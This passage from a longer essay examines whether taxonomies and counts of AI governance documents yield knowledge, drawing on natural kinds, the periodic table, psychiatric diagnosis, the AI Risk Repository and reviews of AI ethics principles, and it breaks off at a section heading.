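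Use is weak evidence that a classification is good, since physicians used the diagnosis "hysteria" for centuries. Publishing a method for building taxonomies doesn't guarantee that people follow it. *An Update for Taxonomy Designers* (Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the research eight years after one such method was published and found that researchers were applying it inconsistently.

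A classification can easily have clear rules, full coverage and no overlap without producing knowledge. Suppose someone sorts AI systems by the first letter of their English names. The rule is clear, every system goes into exactly one of 26 boxes, and any two people will agree on the sorting, but nobody learns anything about the systems. Nickerson and colleagues would reject this scheme because it explains nothing, though it would meet their other criteria.

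Two further tests, validity and prediction, deal with this weakness. A category supports predictions if membership tells people something they didn't use to do the sorting. Nickerson and colleagues call a version of the prediction test, proposed by Parsons and Wand, desirable but not essential, and say that the Linnaean classification of living things doesn't meet it. That example is surprising because, although higher ranks such as "kingdom" may support few specific inferences, someone who learns that a seedling is a sunflower can infer how tall it will grow and how much sun it needs.

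### Categories that support predictions

Philosophers use the term "natural kind" for a grouping that reflects how the world is, not only the interests of the person sorting. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds*, "footwear under $100" is an artificial category because it reflects a shopper's budget. Gold is a natural kind, since anyone who knows that a sample is gold can infer that most acids won't affect it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Natural Kinds* contrasts "water" and "hurricane" with "round and green things", a category that lets people infer nothing about its members except that they are round and green.

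Chemical elements are easy to classify because each has a unique number of protons. Biological species have no such defining feature. *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds* (Boyd, 1991) proposes that a kind can instead be a cluster of properties that often occur together because of some mechanism. Members of a species tend to share anatomy and behaviour, partly because they interbreed. An animal may lack some of these properties, and some populations will be halfway between two species. Boyd argues that a rule removing these borderline cases would be misleading, because new species develop through intermediate populations.

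Boyd's account conflicts with the strict definition in which every object has exactly one place. Where boundaries in the world are gradual, a taxonomy without overlaps may be less accurate than one with them. The conflict matters less for someone designing a checklist, who may accept some inaccuracy in return for boxes people can fill in.

The account also applies to governance categories. Suppose that outside inspection, a published report and a duty to fix faults usually occur together because one law or one profession requires all three. Then people who learn that a company underwent an "audit" can infer that all three probably apply. If the three occur independently, people learn only that somebody called an activity an audit. Guidelines can show which features drafters mention together, but finding out which features occur together in practice, and why, requires observing companies.

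Boyd allows that some categories are mostly conventional. Biologists had to discover what a gene is, whereas people could define "fish fork" more or less as they liked. Legal marriage in New York is partly conventional, because it involves consent, which is psychologically real, and rules about who may conduct the ceremony. The legal category "high-risk AI system" also looks like a mixture. Legislators try to include systems that are likely to cause harm, but they also have to draw lines that officials can apply.

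The philosopher Ian Hacking objected to treating social categories as natural kinds, because people change their behaviour in response to being classified. A company might redesign a product to avoid the label "high-risk", so the category would alter the things it covers. Boyd replies that this does happen, but through ordinary causes that researchers can study. This is persuasive, but a generalisation about high-risk systems could still become out of date soon after the law that defines them takes effect.

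A classification can count as knowledge without being the only correct one. Biologists can group organisms by species or by ecological role, such as eating decaying matter, which fungi, worms and some bacteria all do. Similarly, if one review of AI governance reports five areas and another reports seven, both could be sound, provided that each set helps readers draw conclusions.

### The periodic table and psychiatric diagnosis

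The periodic table is the best-known example of a classification that led to successful predictions. The Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev arranged the known elements by atomic weight and chemical behaviour, and left gaps where the pattern suggested a missing element. In 1871 he spent several pages predicting the properties of three of the missing elements. According to Stewart, an Oxford plant scientist who writes on the periodic system, chemists found all three: gallium in 1875, scandium in 1879 and germanium in 1886.

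An empty place in Mendeleev's table was informative because he could describe the element that should fill it. In a taxonomy of phone applications, an empty combination may suggest a new product, but it doesn't imply that the product must exist. Mendeleev's predictions could also be wrong. He made eleven others in less detail, and they were less successful, partly because he kept too rigidly to the table's structure and never found a proper place for the lanthanides, a group of similar metals.

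Scerri and Worrall (2001), in *Prediction and the Periodic Table*, question whether Mendeleev's predictions helped his reputation as much as people usually say. The Royal Society awarded its 1882 Davy Medal jointly to Mendeleev and Lothar Meyer, and the citation didn't mention the predictions. Scerri and Worrall argue that chemists gave equal weight to how the table accommodated known facts and, later, argon, an unexpected gas. They also say that the table is not a theory and so doesn't directly support any prediction. Mendeleev needed a further claim, that the properties of elements recur in a regular pattern as their weight increases. So the test of prediction applies to a classification together with a claim about why its categories hold. Fitting awkward new cases also counts in a classification's favour, if it could have failed to fit them.

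Studies in the 1960s and 1970s found that psychiatrists often disagreed on the same patient's diagnosis. The American Psychiatric Association responded in 1980 with a new edition of its diagnostic manual, which listed explicit criteria for each disorder. Agreement improved for many diagnoses, though unevenly. In the association's field trials for the fifth edition, published in 2013, kappa (agreement corrected for chance) was only 0.28 for major depression.

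Even perfect agreement wouldn't have shown that the criteria identified a single condition. A diagnosis of major depression requires at least five of nine listed symptoms, so two patients with the same diagnosis may share only one symptom (5 + 5 − 9 = 1). Boyd's account allows that much variety if some mechanism links the symptoms, but psychiatrists don't agree on what the mechanism is or whether there is only one. In 2013 Thomas Insel, then director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, said the diagnostic manual's strength was reliability and its weakness was a lack of validity.

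Some of the manual's diagnoses do support predictions. Lithium prevents relapses in many people with bipolar disorder, for example, and schizophrenia runs in families. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as an open question what makes depression a legitimate scientific category when hysteria is not. Researchers tried to answer that kind of question by following patients over time, studying their relatives and comparing treatments, because coding the manual's text could not answer it.

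### The AI Risk Repository

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026, in *Patterns*) is a good case for these tests because it describes its procedure, including the limits, in unusual detail. The paper sorts risks instead of rules, but it also works from documents and uses the "best fit" method that reviewers of governance documents use.

The AI Risk Repository began with a search for documents that proposed a broad classification of AI risks, which returned 17,288 records. Software ranked the records by likely relevance, learning from the reviewers' decisions. The reviewers screened 7,945 records, stopped when no more relevant ones were appearing, and kept 43 documents. Experts later suggested others, which brought the total to 74. More than a third were preprints, meaning papers circulated before peer review. The team extracted 1,725 risks from these documents, keeping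 the original wording where possible.

The team then built two taxonomies. The Causal Taxonomy classifies each risk by entity (whether a human or an AI system causes it), intent, and timing (before or after deployment). The team began with a 2016 scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, coded a sample of risks, and revised the scheme over three rounds. The Domain Taxonomy has seven domains and 24 subdomains. It is based on a 2022 taxonomy of risks from language models, whose first author was Laura Weidinger of DeepMind. The team added a seventh area, the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems, to the original six.

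#### How it does on the tests

The rules are fairly clear, and each category has a written definition. Coverage looks high, since Slattery and colleagues coded 1,480 risks (86%) in the Causal Taxonomy and 1,506 (87%) in the Domain Taxonomy. Most of the rest lacked detail or didn't fit their definition of a risk. But the Causal Taxonomy has an "Other" option in each of its three dimensions, so any risk that is clear enough to code will fit somewhere. In their main text, they put "Other" at 21%, but that figure covers only which entity causes the risk. The figures in their supplement are 20% for entity, 30% for intent and 25% for timing.

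These shares overlap, but readers can work out their combined effect from a table of combinations in the supplement. The combinations with a definite answer to all three causal questions make up about half of the coded risks, or roughly two in five of the 1,725. The taxonomy leaves at least one of these questions open for the rest.

"Other" also combines different situations. A risk can go there because it arises from an interaction between people and an AI system, or because the original writer didn't specify a cause. In the second case, the classification records a gap in a document, not a claim about the world. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that dividing risks between humans and AI simplifies cases in which both contribute.

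Categories in the Domain Taxonomy can overlap. Disinformation created with AI could belong under "Misinformation" or "Malicious actors & misuse", and the coders chose the more relevant one. This is a reasonable way to build a database, but it lowers the count for the category they didn't choose.

Reliability is the weakest point. Three people coded the risks, but only one person coded each risk and discussed difficult cases with the team. The team checked agreement only on which documents to include. Two reviewers agreed on 21 of 23 sample records and on all of the documents they both checked at the full-text stage, a tenth of the 91. Neither check tested whether another person would give a risk the same code. Slattery and colleagues say they haven't tested whether independent users can apply the taxonomies reliably, and recommend that someone do so.

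The word "causal" also needs care, because the team recorded only the cause that each document gave and deliberately avoided inferring more. The finding that 42% of the risks come from AI systems and 38% from humans therefore describes how writers attribute risks. Slattery and colleagues themselves blur the distinction between attributed and actual causes when they suggest that regulators could address the human share through training requirements and the AI share through technical standards. That would divide regulators' work according to how often writers name each cause.

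The taxonomies have yet to pass a test of prediction. Slattery and colleagues describe their categories as a foundation for forecasting how AI will develop, but they don't test a forecast. One possible test would use the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. People would learn something new from an incident's subdomain if incidents in the same subdomain tended to have similar causes, or if the same remedy worked for them. Some combinations in the Causal Taxonomy are sparse, such as harm that an AI system causes intentionally before deployment, which accounts for less than 2% of the coded risks. Mendeleev could infer missing elements from the gaps in his periodic table, but nobody can tell from the Causal Taxonomy whether its sparse combinations are missing any risks.

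#### What it does establish

One of the two findings the repository supports well is that writers use the same word for different risks. "Privacy" can refer to the risk that a model reveals personal details from its training data, or to the risk of government surveillance. Filtering the training data might reduce the first risk but would do nothing about the second. The Domain Taxonomy puts these risks in different domains, so a reader can see that two frameworks that both list "privacy" may cover different risks.

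Individual frameworks are incomplete. On average they cover 8 of the 24 subdomains, with a range of 1 to 20. A company that used a typical framework as its only checklist would leave out about two-thirds of the subdomains. Whether it would be less safe as a result depends on how much the omitted subdomains matter for its products.

Few frameworks cover some subdomains. AI welfare, which concerns how people should treat AI systems that might be able to suffer, appears in two documents (3%). Multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact with one another, appear in about five (7%). Slattery and colleagues suggest that future frameworks may need to cover such subjects more fully.

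The low figures for AI welfare and multi-agent risks don't show that researchers neglect these subjects. Slattery and colleagues excluded documents that dealt with only one category of risk, so a report entirely about AI welfare would not normally count. They cite one such report, *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* by Robert Long and others, but it isn't among their 74 documents. A subject can have its own literature and still be rare in general frameworks. The coding rule may also lower the figure for multi-agent risks, because a coder could reasonably file a case of AI systems colluding under another heading. Neglect also implies that a subject gets less attention than it needs, and the repository doesn't measure how much attention a subject needs.

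The fact that few documents mention a risk does not show that it is important. Writers may leave out a risk because they overlooked it, because it is new, or because they consider it unlikely or minor. Slattery and colleagues did not record how likely or severe the risks are, and they say that the right balance between subjects would depend on such evidence. They are less careful when they write that their mapping reveals "safe harbors" for innovation, where risks are well understood and manageable. Neither taxonomy records whether a risk is understood or manageable.

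### The argument that a taxonomy is not knowledge

A sceptic could accept all of these details and still hold that a taxonomy is the wrong sort of thing to be knowledge. The argument has three premises:

1. A taxonomy consists only of definitions of categories.
2. A definition is a decision about how to use a word, so it is neither true nor false.
3. Only something that can be true or false can be knowledge.

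It follows that a taxonomy is not knowledge.

Some people would reject the third premise. Juhani Iivari, an information-systems scholar cited by Nickerson and colleagues, counts taxonomies as "conceptual knowledge", which has no truth value but helps researchers develop theories. This defence depends on a broad use of the word "knowledge" that a sceptic can reject. Boyd's work casts doubt on the second premise. Scientists revise the definition of "gene" as they learn more, and a proposed definition can fit the facts badly. The premise is still plausible for categories like "fish fork", and many governance categories may be closer to "fish fork" than to "gene".

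The first premise fails, even for conventional categories. Reviewers define categories and also sort items into them, so they can be wrong about whether an item meets a definition, whether the categories cover the material, or how few items fall into a category. For example, Slattery and colleagues' claim about how few of their frameworks discuss AI welfare would be false if ten of them did. If they also claimed that other coders would get the same result, a reliability study could refute that claim.

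The sceptic can still make the narrower claim that a taxonomy of documents gives no knowledge about harm. The failure of the first premise doesn't refute this claim, because what people learn from a classification depends on what they sorted. Mendeleev sorted elements, and psychiatrists sort patients, whom they can examine again a year later. Slattery and colleagues sorted written descriptions of risks. Someone using their database can learn that two frameworks mean different things by "privacy", but not how often AI systems reveal private information.

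## What agreement among documents shows

The best-known result of document synthesis is convergence, the finding that many documents name the same principles. How much convergence supports the view that the principles are right, or that following them would make AI safer, depends partly on how the documents came to agree, and this can't be learned by counting them.

### The 84 documents

Most people who write about convergence in AI ethics start from the 2019 review by Jobin and colleagues. Because scholarly databases don't index company web pages or ministry reports, the team found 27 documents through four web pages that collected links to AI guidelines. It found 28 more through Google searches for phrases such as "AI principles", checking results up to the 200th. Following references in the documents already found added 17, and the team found another 12 before the search ended on 23 April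 2019. Each document had to be in English, German, French, Italian or Greek and had to express a moral preference for some course of action.

One researcher then attached 3,457 codes to the texts, of which 1,180 concerned ethical principles. Two researchers grouped these codes into 13 categories, with names taken from moral philosophy, and then merged two categories into others, which left 11.

| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Some of the codes it includes |
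|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | explainability, disclosure, communication |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | equality, non-bias, diversity, redress |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | safety, security, prevention |
| Responsibility | 60 | accountability, liability, acting with integrity |
| Privacy | 47 | personal or private information |
| Beneficence (doing good) | 41 | well-being, peace, common good |
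| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | consent, choice, empowerment |
| Trust | 28 | trust |
| Sustainability | 14 | environment, energy |
| Dignity | 13 | dignity |
| Solidarity | 6 | social security, cohesion |

Jobin and colleagues describe an emerging convergence on five principles, each of which appears in more than half of the 84 documents, though none of the 11 principles appears in all of them. Twenty of the documents came from the United States and 14 from the United Kingdom, together 40% of the total.

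The documents differed in four ways. They interpreted principles differently, with justice meaning an absence of bias in some and a right to appeal against decisions in others. They gave different reasons for principles, such as that transparency reduces harm, satisfies the law or wins trust. They applied principles to different people and issues, so that responsibility fell on developers in one text, designers in another and "industry" in a third. They also proposed different measures, some of which conflict. For example, collecting larger and more varied datasets may reduce bias, but it is hard to combine with giving people more control over their data.

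Jobin and colleagues see the frequent calls for transparency and justice as a sign of an emerging moral priority, but they see the low count for sustainability as a problem because AI needs so much energy. The second judgement is reasonable, but it rests on AI's energy use rather than on how often the documents mention sustainability.

### Why numbers might matter

There is a respectable argument that the number of people who agree on an answer can be evidence that it is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* traces the oldest version to the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet, in 1785. If a group votes on a yes-or-no question, each member is more likely to be right than wrong, and members make their mistakes independently, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of five is right about 68%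 of the time and a majority of 85 about 97%. But if each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority of 85 is right about 3% of the time.

Applied to governance documents, the argument needs four premises: the issuers reached their views separately, they mean the same thing by the same word, they are competent to judge the matter, and the sample includes a suitable range of them. In *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, the philosopher Boaz Miller sets similar conditions for treating a scientific consensus as a sign of knowledge. The parties must share the meaning of their terms, draw on several kinds of evidence, and come from varied social backgrounds. Miller is writing about scientists who report studies, but a list of principles may report none, which makes the evidence condition especially hard to meet.

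### Copied texts and the effective sample size

Some issuers produced more than one of the 84 documents. The list published by Jobin and colleagues includes three from the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, and two each from IEEE, IBM, Intel and Microsoft. The two IEEE entries are successive versions of one text. The team found a fifth of its collection by following references, which tends to find documents whose drafters knew one another's work.

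Statisticians can estimate how much such dependence matters. Suppose *n* sources each estimate the same quantity with errors of the same typical size, and *r* is the average correlation between the errors of any two sources. Averaging the estimates then gives the same precision as averaging a smaller number of independent ones:

effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The formula gives *n* if the errors are unrelated (*r* = 0) and one if all the sources make identical errors (*r* = 1). For 84 documents and a correlation of 0.2, it gives 84 ÷ (1 + 83 × 0.2), or about 5. The value of 0.2 is illustrative. Measuring the real correlation would require knowing how often the issuers are wrong together.

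| Average correlation between errors | 84 documents count as | 200 documents count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84 | 200 |
| 0.05 | 16.3 | 18.3 |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Collecting more documents barely helps once they are moderately dependent, because the effective number can't exceed 1 ÷ *r*. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) found that, for sources with normally distributed errors, the upper limits on precision and value "tend to be remarkably low". Dietrich and List describe a related limit for juries in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, where adding jurors cannot make the verdict more reliable than the shared evidence allows.

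The formula gives only a sense of scale, since a document that mentions transparency isn't estimating a number. It also concerns shared errors, and agreement alone doesn't prove that the documents share any. Two accurate thermometers agree because they are both measuring the temperature. Determining whether documents agree for a similar reason requires finding out how they were written.

The best evidence on this comes from *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), which examined the AI guidance that 35 states and Puerto Rico had issued for schools. Wyoming used a template from the non-profit initiative TeachAI word for word, and West Virginia and Utah adapted it. The paper compared the states' texts with TeachAI's and found 6,239 matching ten-word phrases and 88 nearly identical sentences. The phrases overlap, so one copied paragraph produces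 many matches.

Citations show a similar pattern. Of the 36 documents, 28 cite TeachAI, and 16 cite each of two other non-profits, Code.org and Digital Promise. The three organisations wrote TeachAI's toolkit together, so an education official who consults them separately may be getting a single opinion. States also cite one another 61 times, mostly as further reading, but in eight cases they openly adopt another state's text, model or recommendation. Beyond a small shared core, the states mostly cite different material, with 219 of the 328 sources cited by only one state.

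ACLU and CNTR (2026), a civil liberties organisation and a research centre at Brown University, used computational methods to study 1,804 state and federal bills on AI and automated decisions. They report that legislators, too, often borrow language from other bills and refine it.

Texts can resemble one another for reasons other than borrowing. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026), a study of governments' public lists of their AI systems, suggests that similarities may also arise because officials face the same administrative problems or have few words for describing AI. Laws can also make documents alike. In the school guidance, 35 of the 36 documents cover data privacy, and 29 cite the federal law on student records. The officials who wrote them may have thought separately about privacy, but they all had to comply with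 that law.

A copied text still provides some information, because the officials in Wyoming presumably found the template acceptable, but they did not necessarily check whether its advice works.

Later reviews can inherit the same dependence. Ienca and Vayena found agreement on the same five principles in 2020, but they reused the 2019 categories and used the 2019 collection as a source. They searched the new set for keywords based on the 2019 codes and counted a principle as present if a single keyword matched. Their result shows that the vocabulary was still common a year later, but it is weak as independent confirmation.

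### Who is in the sample

The ranking of principles also depends on which issuers the reviewers found. None of the 84 documents in Jobin and colleagues' list has a Chinese issuer, and the team didn't search in Chinese. They acknowledge that their results may lean towards English texts.

Ienca and Vayena found that documents from Council of Europe member countries emphasized solidarity and trust more than documents from elsewhere, and mentioned beneficence and dignity less often. A collection with a different mix of countries could therefore have ranked the less common principles differently. Privacy, justice and fairness varied least between regions, so their high rankings are less likely to depend on which documents were sampled.

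The mix of issuers in a collection also affects how often a principle appears. Jobin and colleagues found that documents mostly mention solidarity in connection with jobs, for example when calling for a strong social safety net. Their collection has 23 documents from companies and business alliances and one from a federation of trade unions. Solidarity appeared in six documents, and it might well have appeared in more if those numbers had been reversed.

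The main danger in treating agreement among documents as evidence that a claim is true is that the issuers may share an interest. Miller imagines a scientific consensus that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, based on several types of studies, all funded by tobacco companies. More such studies would add little reassurance, but support from publicly funded researchers would add much more. By the same reasoning, agreement among a few documents from groups with opposing interests can be better evidence than agreement among dozens from technology companies.

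Counting also gives every document the same weight. The American school guidance ranges from two pages in Hawaii to 408 in Illinois, and each document counts once toward the total for privacy.

### One word for several ideas

Miller describes how the philosopher Steve Fuller distinguishes essential from accidental consensus. In an essential consensus, a group agrees on the same thing using shared standards of evidence. In an accidental one, people give the same answer for their own reasons, as survey respondents may do when they understand a question differently. Whoever words the survey can then raise or lower agreement. Reviewers can similarly affect agreement by deciding how broad a category is. A narrower version of justice and fairness might have appeared in far fewer than 68 documents.

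A reviewer can remove some ambiguities by giving each meaning its own code. "Transparency" can mean publishing source code or telling customers that they are talking to a machine, and a reviewer can record both without deciding which is correct. Fairness is harder, and the philosopher W. B. Gallie's idea of an essentially contested concept helps to explain why. He proposed in 1956 that people can agree that a concept names something valuable, and agree on clear examples of it, yet disagree indefinitely about its proper use, with reasonable arguments on several sides. For example, no test can settle whether a painting is a work of art, though a chemist can settle whether it was painted in oils.

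To see the problem for fairness, suppose a bank receives loan applications from two groups of 100 people. An AI system correctly predicts who would repay, which is 60 people in the first group and 30 in the second. If the bank lends to everyone who would repay, it treats equally reliable applicants equally but approves twice as many people in the first group. If it approves 45 people in each group, the approval rates are equal, but it must turn away at least 15 reliable applicants from the first group and lend to at least 15 people in the second who won't repay. The two policies express different ideas of fairness, and better data can't decide between them because the predictions are already perfect.

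A bank with either policy could publish a commitment to fairness, and a reviewer would count the commitment in either case. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called the shared idea a concept and each more specific account of it a conception. Documents that name fairness agree on the concept. That agreement rules out some positions, such as the view that a lender may reject people because of their ancestry, but it doesn't tell the bank which policy to adopt.

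Governments may differ over privacy in a similar way. Corrêa and colleagues draw on the review by Fjeld's team to contrast a 2018 Chinese white paper with an Indian discussion paper. In their account, the Chinese paper accepts that AI can obtain more information about people than they consented to give, whereas the Indian paper calls for the public to understand the technology well enough to give meaningful consent.

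Fjeld's team suggested that the themes common to its documents might form the "normative core" of AI ethics. *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (2021), a comparison of Chinese and European principles, rejects this on the ground that ethics is by nature not a matter of consensus. That claim is too sweeping, since almost every government now condemns slavery, at least officially. The contrast over consent is a better objection because it identifies a case in which the same word may permit opposite practices.

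### Popular advice that was wrong

Even independent issuers who mean the same thing can be mistaken. *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome* (Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues, 2005) sorted the advice on how to lay a baby down to sleep in 83 books and pamphlets available in Britain from 1940 to 2002. Between 1954 and 1988, a substantial share favoured sleeping on the front, though many recommended the side or back. Benjamin Spock's famous American manual recommended the back in 1955 and the front in 1956. Spock later argued that a baby lying on its back was more likely to choke on vomit, and many other authors repeated his arguments. Gilbert and colleagues found that the advice came from untested theory.

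Gilbert and colleagues also combined the studies that compared babies who had died suddenly and without explanation with healthy babies from the same communities. In the two such studies available by 1970, the combined odds of death were about three times as high for babies who slept on their front as for those who slept on their back. The estimate was imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 7.47), but later research supported it. Gilbert and colleagues calculate that a systematic review of the evidence from 1970 might have prevented more than 10,000 deaths in Britain and at least 50,000 in Europe, the United States and Australasia.

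A reader in the 1970s who counted books would have found many that recommended a dangerous practice. The case shows that inferring safety from popularity can go badly wrong, but it doesn't show how often this happens or give any reason to think that transparency or privacy is harmful. Gilbert and colleagues also sorted documents, and the sorting was useful because they could compare each period's advice with the evidence on deaths.

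People who draft AI principles may be competent to answer some questions but not others. A trade union may know a great deal about how scheduling software affects workers, and an engineer may know which kinds of explanation a system can produce. That knowledge doesn't make either a good judge of whether publishing explanations reduces wrongful refusals of credit.

### Agreement as a political fact

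Convergence can also serve as evidence of what institutions are willing to endorse, and several of the objections above don't undermine this use. Copying makes 84 documents weaker evidence that a principle works, but it doesn't make the agreement less real. A hundred governments that sign one treaty have a firmer agreement than a hundred that happen to draft similar laws. The strength of the agreement depends on whether the issuers have committed themselves and whether they have the authority to do so.

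Ienca and Vayena argue that binding law could begin in the areas identified by the five common principles. They also infer that specific laws are likely to provoke public disagreement, because the documents differ so sharply on details, and that governments will need open democratic debate. These are claims about politics, for which governance documents are relevant evidence. The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt argues, however, that consensus on principles doesn't justify specific rules.

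The school guidance supports a similar reading. Bias, academic integrity and data privacy each appear in 35 of the 36 documents, in states with Republican and Democratic legislatures alike. Memon and colleagues found no statistically significant link between party and the other topics of fairness and responsible use, though 36 documents are too few to rule out modest differences. These figures could help a member of Congress judge which rules on AI in schools might win support from both parties.

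Agreement among documents on a measure can have consequences before anyone has shown that the measure is effective. Companies can prepare for rules that many governments favour, and officials can adopt a text that people already use. Memon and colleagues give the example of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, voluntary advice on making websites usable by disabled people, which the US Department of Justice later adopted as a legal standard. Adoption gave the guidelines legal force but did not show whether disabled people then found websites easier to use.

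A political consensus covers only the people who took part in it, so missing participants matter even more here than in the argument about truth. Ienca and Vayena found that the global South was still underrepresented in their 2020 collection. Corrêa and colleagues, who sought a larger and more diverse set, found that most of their 200 documents came from countries that develop AI, with far fewer from countries that mainly use it. One of their main sources, an inventory of 167 documents, listed two from southern Africa and southern Asia and none from Latin America. They also cite a review by Thilo Hagendorff in which women were only 31% of the authors, excluding documents from AI Now, an institute deliberately led by women.

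In a rich country too, people affected by the rules can be missing from the drafting. Of the 36 school documents, 22 credit contributors. Teachers took part in 15 states and students in five. No state named parents as contributors, although 83% of the documents address families. Tribal or Indigenous communities are discussed in 14% of the documents. The median share of Native pupils is 10.3% in the states that discuss these communities and 0.4% in the others. Memon and colleagues found no such link for rural pupils, English learners or pupils with disabilities, so a large group won't necessarily be mentioned. A low count for a topic may reflect who was absent from the drafting.

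## The gap between principles and practice

A principle that appears in 84 or 200 documents helps people only if somebody builds, buys or runs an AI system differently because of it. Writers on AI ethics call the distance between published principles and daily work the principles-to-practices gap. Few of them deny that it exists, but they disagree about whether better methods and laws can close it or whether publishing principles was the wrong approach from the start.

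### Medicine as a model

The principles that reviewers find in AI documents closely resemble the four principles of medical ethics, and the resemblance gives them some of medicine's credibility. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argues that this credibility is undeserved, because principles work in medicine with the help of four things that AI development lacks. One is a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act in another person's interest.

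| Contrast | Medicine | AI development in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Common aims and fiduciary duties | Practitioners share the aim of promoting patients' health and owe them a duty of loyalty | Companies owe their main duty to shareholders, and developers, users and affected people may want different things |
| Professional history and norms | Long-standing shared standards, which the profession revises after failures | Staff from many disciplines, with short and theoretical codes |
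| Proven methods of translation | Ethics committees, accreditation and precedents from difficult cases | Methods that researchers have tried mostly in universities |
| Legal and professional accountability | Malpractice law, licences and medical boards | Few sanctions, since someone whom a professional body expels can go on working |

Medicine's norms came partly from its worst failures. The American Medical Association's first code, in 1847, dealt only with professional conduct and took a paternalistic view of patients. Nazi doctors' experiments led to the Nuremberg Code of 1947. The Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men's syphilis untreated, helped lead to a federal research law in 1974 and the Belmont Report on research ethics in 1978. Mittelstadt doubts that AI developers will learn the same way. A doctor often sees quickly what a decision did to a patient, whereas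 an engineer may never meet the people a system turned down, and a large team can rarely trace a fault to one member.

Mittelstadt concedes that hospitals have budgets and that private companies develop many treatments, but he argues that strict regulation stops them from sacrificing patients to profit. That regulation makes medicine difficult to use as evidence for or against principles. American medicine acquired its research law, the Belmont Report and the best-known statement of its four principles between 1974 and 1979, so the history can't show how much the principles contributed on their own.

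### Each step needs its own justification

Mittelstadt's argument about translation matters most for document synthesis. Turning a principle into practice takes at least two steps, first to a general norm and then to a specific requirement. A ministry that endorses accountability might adopt the norm that an outside auditor should examine every hiring system before release. An official might then require the auditor to compare rejection rates for men and women on 5,000 past applications. Someone who accepts accountability can still reject the norm, perhaps because a right to compensation would do more for rejected applicants. Even a supporter of outside audits can reject the requirement, because past applicants may differ from future ones.

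Turning a principle into rules involves choices that depend on the technology, the setting and local expectations as well as on the principle. Mittelstadt concludes that each stage needs its own justification, and that widespread agreement on a principle doesn't carry over to the rules people derive from it. This would hold even if every issuer meant the same thing by "accountability". In practice the difficulty is greater, because concepts such as fairness and dignity are essentially contested, and developers have to decide for themselves what these concepts mean.

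A principle such as accountability still matters because it gives a rule its purpose, but having a purpose isn't evidence that the rule achieves it. The norm in the hiring example depends on outside auditors catching faults the company would have missed, and the requirement depends on 5,000 records being enough to reveal them. Both are factual claims, and the number of documents that name accountability isn't evidence for either.

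*From AI ethics principles to practices* (Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas, 2024) offers a three-step procedure for the middle of this process and applies it to defence. An independent ethics board, with members from several interested groups, interprets the principles and derives criteria for high-risk systems. The board can record its reasons, which meets part of Mittelstadt's demand. Those reasons would not by themselves show whether systems that meet the criteria cause less harm.

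### The four contrasts in 2026

The contrast in accountability has weakened most since 2019. The EU's AI Act makes companies legally answerable for high-risk systems and allows fines, although the main duties for those systems don't start until December 2027. The Act doesn't license AI developers, so an engineer who builds an unlawful system can take the same job elsewhere, unlike a doctor who has lost a licence. Mittelstadt wanted to introduce licences, beginning with developers of high-risk AI, and to shift attention from individuals to organisations. The Act is closer to the second reform.

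Leading developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also published safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous capabilities they will test for and the safeguards they will then apply. These frameworks are much more specific than the company principles of 2018, so they provide some of the translation from principles into practice that Mittelstadt found missing. They deal mainly with severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, and offer little to someone wrongly refused a loan by software. Each company writes and revises its own framework, and whether companies keep these commitments needs separate study.

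The contrast in aims holds almost entirely. The AI Act protects users and other people, but it doesn't require companies to put users' interests before their own.

Norms and methods have partly changed. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn et al., 2026) reviewed 161 studies, published from 2019 to August 2025, of people who work on AI in companies. It found growing awareness of responsible AI, more professional and routine work on it, and wider use of toolkits and guidelines. But many practitioners still lacked training and support from their employers, and the tools often didn't suit their products.

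Deng and colleagues also grouped findings into themes, but the studies they reviewed had observed or questioned practitioners, so their themes can describe practice as well as stated intentions. The evidence is still mostly what people told researchers. Interviews were the main method, used in 106 of the studies with an average of 27 participants. People who agree to an interview about responsible AI may care about it more than their colleagues do. Only nine studies included participants from Asia.

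Researchers can also read the instructions that developers write for AI coding agents, programs that write and change software largely on their own. *Ethics by Configuration* (Gao and Banyongrakkul, 2026) used a language model to search 40,079 instruction files from 8,893 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. It found statements related to ethics in 39.4% of the files, concentrated on accountability, transparency, privacy and reliability. So the vocabulary of the principles reaches working documents. But public frameworks aim to protect society and users, while the statements in these files mainly concerned developers, maintainers and other contributors. An instruction to record who approved a change, for instance, would serve accountability within a team but might do nothing for the public. The files also show only what developers asked for, which may differ from what the agents did.

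Counts of "implementations" of AI principles can overstate progress. *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (Tidjon and Khomh, 2022) counted 121 implementations in 14 countries, including 28 pieces of software and 10 training courses, but 61 were guidelines, laws, standards or governance arrangements. By this definition, a government can implement a principle by issuing another document. The paper concluded that effective tools and practical courses were lacking.

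### Why principles stall

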